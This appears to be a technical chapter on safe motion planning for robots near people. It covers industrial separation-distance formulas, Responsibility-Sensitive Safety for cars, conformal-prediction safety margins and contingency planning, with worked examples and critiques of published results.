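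Their main test gave the robot two possible goals for a person who was heading for a point midway between them. The ordinary Bayesian predictor put most of its probability on paths to the two listed goals, and in simulation the robot drove into the person. The new predictor classed walking straight ahead as likely, because that direction is close enough to both goals, so the robot went round the person. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a small wheeled robot with a real participant, tracked by motion capture 200 times a second. These are single scenarios, without collision rates or travel times over repeated runs. The unlisted goal also lay between the listed ones. If the person had turned round and walked the other way, the robot would have classed those actions as unlikely and discarded them.

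The same mathematics can show how long a robot might need to stay cautious. In one example, a person either walks straight ahead or wanders at random, and the robot starts 90 per cent sure that they wander. If they walk straight, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90 per cent sure of it. It takes longest when the person keeps veering about 15 degrees off the line, which is just straight enough to be plausible for someone walking straight ahead. A planner could guard against both kinds of behaviour for 11.2 seconds and be less cautious afterwards.

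### The distance factory robots must keep

Deployed industrial robots already use a simple form of worst-case planning. Their main safety standard is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). One method it permits for working near people is *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot must stop before anyone can touch it. ISO first set out the details in a 2016 technical specification, then incorporated most of that specification into the revised part of the standard on complete installations (ISO, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts and notes that the formula for the required distance between robot and person is now in a binding annex.

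The formula gives the *protective separation distance*, the smallest gap allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes it from the specification as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The table explains the terms and calculates them for two robots. The figures for the arm come from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors. The arm moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100 milliseconds. The invented delivery robot moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and has an allowance of 0.1 metres for sensing.

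| Term | What it covers | Robot arm | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 0.166 m | 1.92 m |
| $S_r$ | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.020 m | 0.30 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's movement while braking | 0.050 m | 0.75 m |
| $C + Z_d + Z_r$ | Reaching into the sensed area before detection, and errors in both positions | – | 0.10 m |
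| $S_p$ | Total | 0.236 m | 3.07 m |

The arm's total is probably too low. An arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s to rest in a tenth of a second travels 25 centimetres, not 5. This correction raises the total to about 44 centimetres, before any allowance for error in locating the person.

The person's speed in $S_h$ is 1.6 m/s unless the system measures it. The formula has no place for a belief, because it covers a person who walks straight at the robot from the moment a sensor could detect them. Someone who means to hand over a part and someone who is looking at their phone get the same distance. Apart from reaction time and sensing error, this is also the line where $V = 0$ in the straight-line game. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns it round to give the highest speed allowed at a gap $S$:

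$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{w^2 + (aT)^2 - 2a(C - S)} - aT - w,$$

where $T$ is the reaction time and $C$ now stands for all the sensing terms together.

Many installations apply the rule coarsely. According to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), they typically don't measure the person's speed, and they divide the floor into zones where the robot runs at full speed, runs slowly or stops. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a laser scanner and a smoother rule, in which speed falls linearly from normal at the outer boundary to zero at the inner one. More precise sensing allows a smaller gap. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that compute reachable sets for both the arm and the person. If the system tracks the person's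 pose continuously, these methods let the arm keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away.

Using the person's measured speed reintroduces prediction. If the delivery robot replaced 1.6 m/s with the measured speed of someone standing still, its distance would fall from 3.07 metres to 1.15, but the person could start walking during the 1.2 seconds the robot needs to react and stop. A system that uses measured speed must also assume a limit on how fast people can accelerate, or it is predicting that they will carry on as they are.

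The rule is harder to apply to walking robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies a related standard, ISO 13855, to a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks them. The minimum distance between the curtain and the danger is $S = KT + C$, where $K$ is the person's approach speed, $T$ is the stopping time and $C$ is an added distance. The standard fixes $K$ at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. With a stopping time of half a second and a $C$ of 0.13 metres, the minimum would be 0.93 metres for a walking body and 1.13 metres for a reaching hand. But a humanoid's stopping time depends on where it is in its stride and on the software that keeps it upright, and the robot can walk towards the curtain. The paper therefore restricts the humanoid's speed and route, uses the longest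 stopping time the robot's developers measured, and does not call the result a certified distance.

ISO limits the standard to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and admit only working adults. It doesn't apply to service robots that the public can approach, such as a delivery robot on a pavement. It also doesn't cover the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. The restriction makes sense because a factory can lock its gates and train its staff, so 1.6 m/s is a fair limit there. But the cyclist in Jersey City could easily have been moving at 5 m/s, which increases the delivery robot's distance to 7.15 metres.

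### Reasonable worst cases on the road

Cars can't keep a distance that covers everything other drivers might physically do, since any oncoming car could swerve across the line. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed an alternative in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* plans for the worst that others might reasonably do. For a car following another at speed $v_r$, while the one in front travels at $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

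$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The car behind may accelerate at up to $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The car in front brakes at $b_{\max}$ at most.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². The safe gap is 40 metres. A rule that allowed for the front car stopping instantly would require 65 metres. At this speed, the 25-metre difference depends only on $b_{\max}$. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 45 metres, and a car that keeps to 40 could hit it.

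Like the factory rule, this rule needs no estimate of intent. The factory's separation distance is meant to prevent contact with a moving robot, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. Its other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility. If everyone follows the rules, there are no collisions, but a car that is not at fault under the model may still hit someone who breaks them.

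That is a reasonable arrangement between drivers, who have licences and know the rules, but it is harder to defend for pedestrians. A designer could assume that reasonable people don't step in front of a delivery robot without looking, and the robot could then pass everyone at full speed. That assumption would leave a small child who runs out unprotected. The formula can't be used to decide what counts as reasonable, because that means deciding who must look out for whom.

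### What a worst-case guarantee is worth

The argument for worst-case planning is that no other guarantee can be trusted. Showing that a robot has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone at each meeting takes about 3,000 meetings without a collision, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and a change in the predictor or the neighbourhood can invalidate the result. Worst-case planning can instead rely on a limit on walking speed, which an engineer can check with a stopwatch. It also avoids a problem with chance constraints, where the search for the quickest plan selects routes whose risk the robot has underestimated, because a fixed bound doesn't depend on estimated probabilities.

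Critics answer that the resulting robot often can't do its job. Akella and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that may find no acceptable path through rubble. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, say that planning only for worst cases makes cars overcautious. If the delivery robot applied the separation formula to its full speed, it could pass someone a metre away at only 0.41 m/s and someone half a metre away at only 0.06 m/s, so it would hardly move on a narrow, busy pavement.

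Worst-case reasoning also leads to poor choices when no action is completely safe. If a delivery robot had to move, worst-case reasoning would make it go instead of creep just to save 3 seconds, as would CVaR with a very small $\alpha$. Using a range of probabilities avoids this mistake, because creeping is still far better than going when the chance is 0.6. This is a good reason to prefer distributional robustness when the designer can justify a range.

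The guarantee holds only if people stay below the assumed speed, the sensors detect them and the brakes perform as measured. If 1 person in 500 runs, a robot designed for walkers has no guarantee for that person, and the designer has in effect accepted some probability of meeting a runner without writing it down. Raising the assumed speed to cover runners would make the robot slower around everyone else too. With an assumed speed of 5 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s, the delivery robot would have to slow from 1.5 m/s to 0.53 m/s at a gap of 3.07 metres.

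The bounds are still useful, because walking speed and braking distance are far easier to measure than intent, and over short times the bounds leave the robot plenty of room. A walker's reachable set covers 2 square metres at half a second and fills the street only at several seconds. This favours using both methods in one robot, with a fixed-bound filter for the last second or so before contact and a belief about intent for planning further ahead. The planner then has to take the filter into account, so that it can predict a stop and slow down or steer away early. Otherwise it will keep choosing to pass people at full speed, and the filter will keep braking the robot.

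## Safety guarantees calibrated on data

A robot that assumes a maximum walking speed can usefully bound where a person could be for about a second. To plan further ahead, it has to forecast where people will go, and some of its forecasts will be wrong. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, measures how wrong a forecaster has been in the past and uses that to set a safety margin. Engineers can apply it to any forecaster, including a neural network, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

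### From past errors to a safety radius

The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, keeps the recordings that train the forecaster apart from the recordings that test it. For the delivery robot it works like this:

1. Train the forecaster on one group of recorded walks, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on 400 other walks. For each one, note the largest distance between the forecast and the person's actual position at any moment in the next few seconds.
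3. Sort the 400 errors from smallest to largest.
4. For $n$ errors and a wanted coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the error with rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. For 90 per cent coverage, $401 \times 0.9 = 360.9$, so this is the 361st smallest.
5. Draw a circle with that radius around every forecast position of the next person.

If the 361st smallest of the 400 errors is 0.8 metres, there is at least a 90 per cent probability that the next person will stay within 0.8 metres of the forecast throughout the walk. This is because, if the new walk resembles the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The error falls inside the radius if it takes one of the first 361 places, and 361/401 is just over 0.9. The guarantee holds even if the forecaster is poor, but large forecast errors produce a large radius.

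"Resembles" here stands for an assumption called *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 401 walks is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one population, but not if the recordings come from weekday mornings and the robot then works on Saturday nights.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 400 walks that the engineer might have recorded, and some sets give lower coverage. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives the formula for the coverage that a particular set provides. With 400 walks, about one engineer in twenty would get a true coverage below 87.5 per cent.

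It matters more that the guarantee is an average over people. Suppose a forecaster always predicts that a person at the kerb will stay there, but 5 per cent of people cross. About 380 of the 400 errors are then a few centimetres, and about 20 are several metres. The robot's margin is the 361st smallest error, which is a few centimetres, so the robot passes close to everyone. That margin covers about 95 per cent of people, more than the engineer asked for, but nobody who crosses.

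Raising the coverage to 95 per cent would make the robot keep several metres away from everybody. If 10 per cent of people cross, as in the running example, the radius is then the 381st smallest error, which will almost certainly come from someone who crossed. A set with a separate region for each intent can show that a person will probably be in one place but might be in another, which a single circle around one forecast can't. A set can also list the possible intents, so that the robot can ask for help when more than one remains.

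### How many recordings a guarantee takes

The rank $k$ can't be larger than the number of errors. If it is, the method returns an infinite radius. A finite one requires

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1,$$

which is 99 errors for 99 per cent coverage and 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million. An engineer who wants a promise about one particular set of recordings, and not an average over possible sets, needs about three times as many. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a rule of this stricter kind, which requires $(1-\alpha)^n$ to be no larger than the accepted chance of an unlucky set. The last column sets that chance at 5 per cent.

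| Coverage | Fewest errors, on average over sets | Fewest errors, with 95% confidence in this set |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | 99,999 | About 300,000 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | About 3 million |

At these minimum sizes, the radius is the largest error in the recordings, so one unusual walk can determine it. An engineer can use fewer recordings only by assuming something about the shape of the error distribution's tail, the kind of assumption conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

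Two facts make these numbers less of a problem. Not everyone who leaves the circle gets hit, so the engineer can allow a miss rate higher than the acceptable collision rate, but must then estimate how many misses end in collisions. The robot can also use the person's reachable set instead of the conformal circle whenever the circle is larger than that set or infinite.

### How the radius enters a planner

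Lars Lindemann, Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues built such a radius into a motion planner in 2023, in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, summarise the method. The planner looks for the cheapest path that would be safe for every walk inside the tube that the circles form. If the robot must stay at least $d$ from a person, this reduces to

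$$\lVert x_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert \ge d + r \quad\text{at every step } t,$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's planned position, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast position of the person and $r$ the radius. With $d = 0.5$ and $r = 0.8$ metres, the delivery robot keeps 1.3 metres from the forecast path.

The error score is the largest error over the whole walk, so the guarantee covers the whole walk and the planner doesn't have to add up the risks of separate steps. But the same radius then applies one second ahead and five seconds ahead, although forecasts are much better at one second. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) divide each error by a constant for that time ahead before taking the largest. If the constants are typical errors of 0.1 metres at one second and 0.4 metres at three, and the ranked score is 2, the radii are 0.2 and 0.8 metres. Badly chosen constants make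 the circles larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee holds only if the planner can find such a path. As with a limit on the probability of harm, the designer needs a second rule for when it can't.

### Limiting an average loss

A coverage guarantee treats a person who strays 5 centimetres outside the circle the same as one who strays 2 metres. *Conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, limits the average of a loss instead. The loss $L(\lambda)$ must lie between 0 and some maximum $B$, and it must never rise as the margin $\lambda$ gets wider. The method takes the smallest margin for which

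$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ treats the next person as the worst possible case. If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss for that person is at most $\alpha$. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula again gives the 361st smallest error.

Suppose the loss is the distance a person goes beyond the margin, up to 2 metres, and the designer allows an average loss of 5 centimetres. In 99 recorded walks, the forecaster was off by 0.2 metres in 94 and by 1.2 metres in five. The margin is then 0.6 metres, because the five overshoots of 0.6 metres plus the extra 2 metres total 5 metres, which is 0.05 metres when divided by 100. Coverage of 90 per cent would have required a margin of 0.2 metres, and coverage of 95 per cent a margin of 1.2 metres. In all five walks with the larger error, the person still goes beyond the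 0.6-metre margin. A limit on the average loss is therefore only as good as the designer's choice of loss, which raises the same questions as deciding how much weight to give a harm.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* uses the method to set a threshold $\lambda$ for a control barrier function, a filter that limits how fast a robot may use up its safety margin. The robot has to predict what the person will do next to judge whether an action respects that limit. The filter therefore permits only actions whose predicted barrier value is at least $\lambda$, instead of at least zero, as in an ordinary filter. The loss is the amount by which the error in the barrier value exceeds $\lambda$.

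Successive moments of an encounter depend on each other, so they aren't exchangeable. The researchers gave more weight to later moments and added a term $\beta$ to the guarantee to account for any remaining mismatch, though they acknowledge that $\beta$ is hard to compute. They calculated margins from simulated encounters, then trained a small neural network to choose a margin from the current positions, the distance and the predicted barrier value.

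In the first test, a simulated person met the robot head-on and passed on a random side. The second used five crowd layouts, with people simulated by a model trained on recordings of pedestrians. The researchers ran the head-on test and each layout 100 times.

| Controller | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, no margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
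| Barrier filter, fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Barrier filter, adaptive margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |
| Planner that samples many paths | – | – | 34.4% | 77.6% |

The crowd results are good evidence for adapting the margin, since the robot had fewer collisions with the adaptive filter than with the fixed one and reached the goal more than twice as often. The head-on results are less clear because the fixed margin was so wide that the robot rarely got past. The researchers didn't try a narrower fixed margin, which might have done as well as the adaptive filter.

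The results are less informative about the guarantee. The researchers aimed for 99 per cent safety at each step and acknowledge that the robot fell slightly short, because the network only estimates the right margin. Their settings also don't guarantee that level of safety. The theorem guarantees safety with probability $1-\gamma$ if the robot adds $(\alpha+\beta)/\gamma$ to $\lambda$. The researchers set $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which guarantees safety with a probability of only 1 per cent. For 99 per cent, $\gamma$ would have to be 0.01 and the addition at least 1. A robot at rest would then have to be at least 1.4 metres from someone standing still, instead of 1 metre. The online filter, as the paper describes it, uses $\lambda$ without any addition.

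Even if the 99 per cent figure were accurate, it would apply to only one step of a tenth of a second. If the steps were independent, an eight-second encounter would have only a 45 per cent chance of passing without a violation.

### Conformal margins and tail risk

A planner that picks the best-looking of several plans tends to pick one whose safety it has overestimated. Chang and Ahmed (2026) address this in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* by calibrating after the planner has chosen. They run the complete planner on recorded traffic, let it choose one of 15 paths, and compare the clearance it predicted for that path with the clearance the path would have had. They take a correction from the ranked differences and subtract it from every later prediction. If the result is zero or more, the plan receives a certificate.

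The predicted clearance can come from a single forecast or from CVaR, which here means the average over the worst share of sampled forecasts. Chang and Ahmed compared the two on 300 driving sessions in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, using half for calibration and half for testing.

| Prediction | Target coverage | Correction | Actual coverage | Plans certified | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
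| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

The fall in the correction from 1.43 metres to 3 centimetres overstates the improvement, because CVaR estimates are already pessimistic and need less correction. The share of plans that receive a certificate is a better measure. It rose by 19 percentage points at the lower target and more than doubled at the higher one. False certificates at the lower target amounted to one session in 150 compared with three, too few to show a difference.

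A guarantee that holds on average across the three cities may not hold in Singapore alone. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for the single forecast ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore, although a few bad forecasts could account for much of the gap because each city had only 50 calibration sessions. A 10 per cent limit on false certificates applies to the share of all plans that are both certified and unsafe, so more than 10 per cent of certified plans could be unsafe.

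*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) uses both ideas to train a robot. The method replaces the circle with an ellipse that stretches in the direction where recent forecasts have been least accurate. After every observation, the ellipse grows if the forecast missed and shrinks slightly if it succeeded. With a target of 10 per cent misses, for example, it might grow by 9 centimetres after a miss and shrink by 1 after a success, so its size settles only when about one forecast in ten misses. During training, the robot is penalised for entering the ellipses, and the size of the penalty depends on how badly the worst 5 per cent of recent runs went on average.

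Li and colleagues simulated 20 people in a 12-metre square and, after training, changed how the people moved. In the three altered settings, the robot collided 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points less often than it did with rival methods. The ellipses covered people's positions more often than adaptive circles did, with 60 per cent less area. The resizing rule adjusts to changes of any kind, but it controls only the long-run share of misses, so a robot could have few misses on an empty pavement and many when a crowd arrives. The researchers also cap the size of the region at 1 metre, which keeps the robot moving but reduces coverage when forecasts are off by more than that.

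### When the radius changes what people do

All these guarantees assume that the next encounter will resemble the recorded ones, but the safety margin can change how people behave. For example, an engineer might record 400 walks past a robot that passes so close that people step aside. Calibrating on these walks gives a margin of 0.8 metres. With that margin, the robot stays far enough away that people have no reason to step aside, so a forecaster trained to predict sidesteps makes errors that the recordings don't contain. The engineer can record another 400 walks with the new margin, but calibrating on them will give a different margin, which will change people's behaviour again.

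This can make the old radius too large or too small, as Binny and Dixit found in simulations of vehicles that avoid each other. They calibrated once, on 1,000 encounters in which the vehicles used no margin. When one of two vehicles then used the margin, only 0.3 per cent of positions fell outside the predicted region, though they had allowed 15 per cent, and the excess caution caused deadlocks. When three vehicles all used margins, 40.4 per cent fell outside, though they had allowed only 10 per cent.

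They respond by repeating the calibration until the radius stops changing. Let $T(r)$ be the radius that calibration would give if the robot were using radius $r$. The goal is a fixed point, where $T(r) = r$. If $T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r$, a robot that starts with no margin gets 0.4 metres, then 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and approaches 0.8. The radii converge because changing the radius by a metre changes the next calibrated radius by only half a metre. If it changed by more than a metre, successive radii could move further and further apart. Binny and Dixit's theorem has the same condition, but splits the effect into two factors. The sensitivity of other people's behaviour to the radius, multiplied by the sensitivity of the radius to their behaviour, must be below 1.

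The procedure ran 250 encounters per round and blended each new radius with the old one to damp the changes. It stopped after four rounds. One version kept the same forecaster, and the other retrained it every round.

| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Outside region (limit 15%) | Success | Three vehicles: collisions | Outside region (limit 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43% | – | 57% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
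| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

Repeating the calibration brought the share of misses much closer to its target in both settings, and retraining helped further. But with three vehicles, the version without retraining didn't settle. When Binny and Dixit ran it past the stopping point, the radii began to change again, so four stable rounds did not prove that it had reached a fixed point.

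The bigger difficulty is that the guarantee applies only once the process has converged. Before then, the robot in the invented example uses a radius of 0.4 metres in a round that calls for 0.6. In the simulation with two vehicles, 42.5 per cent of the encounters in the first round ended in a collision, which would rule out collecting data from real pedestrians this way.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues approach the fixed point from the safe side. They start with a radius large enough to be safe and shrink it gradually, allowing at each update for the most that people could change their behaviour in response. This requires two bounds. One limits how far any person's path can shift when the robot's controls change by a given amount, and the other limits how much those controls change per metre of radius. Their product is $\kappa$. If the errors recorded with the present radius $r$ call for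 a radius of $q$, the next radius must satisfy

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,\lvert r' - r\rvert, \quad\text{so}\quad r' = \frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa} \ \text{ when } q \le r.$$

With $r = 2$ metres, $q = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 0.25$, the next radius is 1.04 metres, whereas ordinary recalibration would have dropped it straight to 0.8. If $\kappa$ is below 1 and the planner can find a path, every round has the promised coverage with a stated confidence, even if the process never converges. The proof of convergence requires $\kappa$ below one third.

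A simulation tested the method on a car and a pedestrian who veers away from it, using a forecaster that ignored the veering. Each round had 1,000 encounters, and the target was 90 per cent coverage. The method's radius shrank to about 0.78 metres, and its coverage stayed on target. Ordinary recalibration had almost no coverage in the early rounds but recovered later. A radius calibrated once, at about 0.54 metres, lost almost all coverage and never recovered.

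A second test, with one quadcopter flying among five others, is much weaker evidence. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1, but none of the four methods had a collision, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The researchers also set $\kappa$ to 0.6, a value for which their convergence proof doesn't hold.

The method also needs a lot of data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues subtract an allowance from the permitted miss rate to be confident that the guarantee holds for each particular set of recordings. With 1,000 encounters and 95 per cent confidence, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points. This is less than the 10 per cent miss rate permitted at 90 per cent coverage, but more than the 1 per cent permitted at 99 per cent coverage. Reaching 99 per cent with the same formula would take about 15,000 encounters in every round, although a sharper rule such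 as Cherenson and Panagou's would need far fewer.

When intent is hidden, the hardest assumption to justify is the bound on how far a person's path can shift. Someone at the kerb might cross if the robot looks slow enough and wait if it doesn't. If they are close to that threshold, a slight change in the robot's speed shifts their path by several metres, so any valid bound is very large and $\kappa$ is far above 1. The simulated pedestrian has no such threshold, because the force that pushes them away from the car varies smoothly with distance. Binny and Dixit's assumption is easier to believe when intent is hidden, because it concerns the distribution of behaviour across many encounters. If people have different thresholds, a slight change in speed changes the decisions of only a few. A designer therefore has to choose between a stronger guarantee whose assumption pedestrians probably violate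 and a weaker one whose assumption they might satisfy.

In 2026, Cherenson and Panagou extended the bounded-shift method to teams of cooperating robots, such as several that carry one load. Robots on the same team make related errors, so the method gives each type of robot a single score per mission and treats missions, rather than individual robots, as independent. A bound on responses is more credible in this setting because an engineer can derive it from the robots' own software, but the difficulty remains for pedestrians, whose responses cannot be bounded this way.

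Rahaman and colleagues address changes from outside the robot, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility. They train a model to generate artificial forecast errors for the conditions the robot currently observes, calibrate on those errors, and widen the radius to allow for the difference between artificial and real ones. In a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles, this kept coverage at its 90 per cent target in ten altered environments. A radius from fixed recordings often led to safety violations when the robot planned only once at the start, but replanning at each step prevented many of them. Artificial errors are easy to generate, but they don't overcome the limits on sample size, because even a million of them contain no more information about rare behaviour than the real recordings used to train the model. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes caused by the robot's own behaviour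 to future work.

An engineer can avoid all assumptions about how people respond by fixing the whole robot, radius included, before collecting any data. Chang and Ahmed say that extending their own guarantee to a car in continuous operation would take this kind of calibration, and they do not yet claim such a guarantee. In their main test, the recorded traffic couldn't react to the path the planner chose. If the fixed radius proves too small, the engineer has to enlarge it and start again with new encounters. This is hardly different from testing a finished robot on the street, and 99.999 per cent coverage at each meeting requires the 300,000 meetings in the table. The coverage figure would also stop being valid if people changed how they treat the robots, for instance once regulars on a route learned that the robot always gives way.

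## Looking, waiting and asking before acting

Calibration measures a robot's uncertainty about people but doesn't reduce it. The robot can often reduce that uncertainty by watching a little longer or by asking. Both take time, and asking also takes someone's attention, so the robot needs a way to judge whether the information is worth the delay or interruption.

### What an observation is worth

The *value of information* is how much the robot's expected cost falls if it can observe something before it chooses:

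$$\mathrm{VOI} = \min_a E[C(a)] - E_o\Bigl[\min_a E[C(a)\mid o]\Bigr].$$

The first term is the cost of the best action the robot can take now. The second is the average cost, over the possible observations $o$, of the best action it can take after seeing $o$.

If a collision counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds, the delivery robot's best action is to creep, with an expected loss of 4 seconds. Knowing the person's intent for certain would reduce the expected loss to 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8 seconds. This would save 3.2 seconds, more than the 1.5 seconds that the chime in the earlier example takes.

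Most cues are less reliable. Suppose the direction of the person's feet correctly indicates their intent 90 per cent of the time, whether they mean to cross or to stay.

| Cue | Probability | Belief in crossing | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests crossing | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5 | Creep or wait | 8 s |
| Suggests staying | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.01 / 0.82 = 0.012 | Go | 2.44 s |

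The average is 0.18 × 8 + 0.82 × 2.44 = 3.44 seconds, so the cue lowers the average by only 0.56 seconds. If the robot had to stop for a full second to read the cue, it would do better to start creeping immediately.

A cue that is right 85 per cent of the time has no value here, because the robot creeps whether the cue moves its belief to 0.39 or to 0.02. The head turn in the earlier examples has no value here for the same reason, although it saved a lot of time for a robot with a 0.01 limit on the chance of a collision. The value of an observation therefore depends on the decision criterion as well as on the person.

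A useful cue can also make the robot more dangerous. With the 90 per cent cue, the robot goes past one in ten of the people who mean to cross, so the chance of a collision at each meeting is 0.002, compared with 0.001 if it creeps past everyone. The planner chooses the riskier option because it cuts the average delay from 3 seconds to 1.44. If the planner treated a collision as equivalent to 5,000 seconds of delay, the robot would creep when the cue suggested staying, and the cue would reduce the average total of delay and collision penalty by 3.6 seconds.

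If looking adds no cost, a robot that minimises expected cost is never worse off for looking, because it can ignore what it sees. But looking can make a robot that minimises CVaR worse off by its own measure. In the earlier choice between creeping and a detour, this robot preferred to creep, but would have switched to the detour after learning the person's intent, whatever it was. It should therefore accept some extra cost to avoid looking. Few people would want a robot to do that, which is another reason to use the nested version of CVaR for a series of decisions.

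### Keeping more than one plan open

A robot doesn't have to stop for information that will arrive anyway. A *contingency plan* has one shared beginning and a separate continuation for each possible intent. The plan splits at the *branching time* $t_b$, when the planner assumes that the robot will know which intent is the true one. The planner minimises

$$J_{\text{shared}}(0,t_b) + \sum_i b(i)\,J_i(t_b,T),$$

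where $J_i$ is the cost of the continuation for intent $i$ and $T$ is the end of the plan. The shared part must be safe for every intent, but each continuation has to be safe only for its own.

Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a spot 3 metres ahead where the person might cross. It brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it needs 0.75 metres to stop. If it follows a single plan that is safe whether the person crosses or stays, it must slow down for everyone. With a contingency plan, it can keep its full speed for 1.5 seconds, covering 2.25 metres, and then either brake or carry on. If the person shows their intent in that time, the robot loses no time when the person stays.

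If the robot needs 2 seconds to be sure what the person will do, a branching time of 1.5 seconds is too early, because the robot reaches its last chance to brake while still uncertain. It must then brake for everybody or act on the more likely intent and risk being wrong. If it slowed to 1.2 m/s at the start, it could wait the full 2 seconds before choosing between the two continuations and lose only about 0.4 seconds.

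The branching time $t_b$ connects two methods. A plan that branches after one step makes the same assumption as QMDP, the shortcut in which the robot expects to learn the intent immediately, while a plan that never branches is a single plan for all intents. The wrong $t_b$ can therefore make a planner too bold or too timid.

### When to branch

*RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) combines contingency planning with a belief about other drivers and a limit on risk. At every step, the planner updates the belief by Bayes' rule and samples many shared beginnings and continuations. It discards any path whose risk is over the limit, then starts on the best-scoring combination that remains.

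Risk here is the chance of a collision multiplied by its severity, and the planner gives later risks less weight. Severity is the closing speed multiplied by the car's share of the two vehicles' combined mass. For two cars of equal mass closing at 10 m/s, severity is 5, so an immediate 1 per cent chance of a collision just reaches the limit of 0.05. Including severity partly fixes the main fault of a limit on probability, which treats a bump and a serious crash alike. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the measure isn't coherent and that it leaves out how vulnerable the other person is.

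In simulation, the planner met two cars with unknown intentions at a T-junction. Each planner tested had 100 runs, and the contingency planners branched 2.4 seconds into a 5-second plan.

| Planner | Distance covered | Closest distance to a car | Highest acceleration or braking | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency plan, updated belief | 91.3 m | 1.58 m | 2.9 m/s² | 0% |
| Contingency plan, predictor's own probabilities | 85.6 m | 1.94 m | 3.0 m/s² | 0% |
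| One plan for all intents | 83.2 m | 2.08 m | 1.2 m/s² | 0% |
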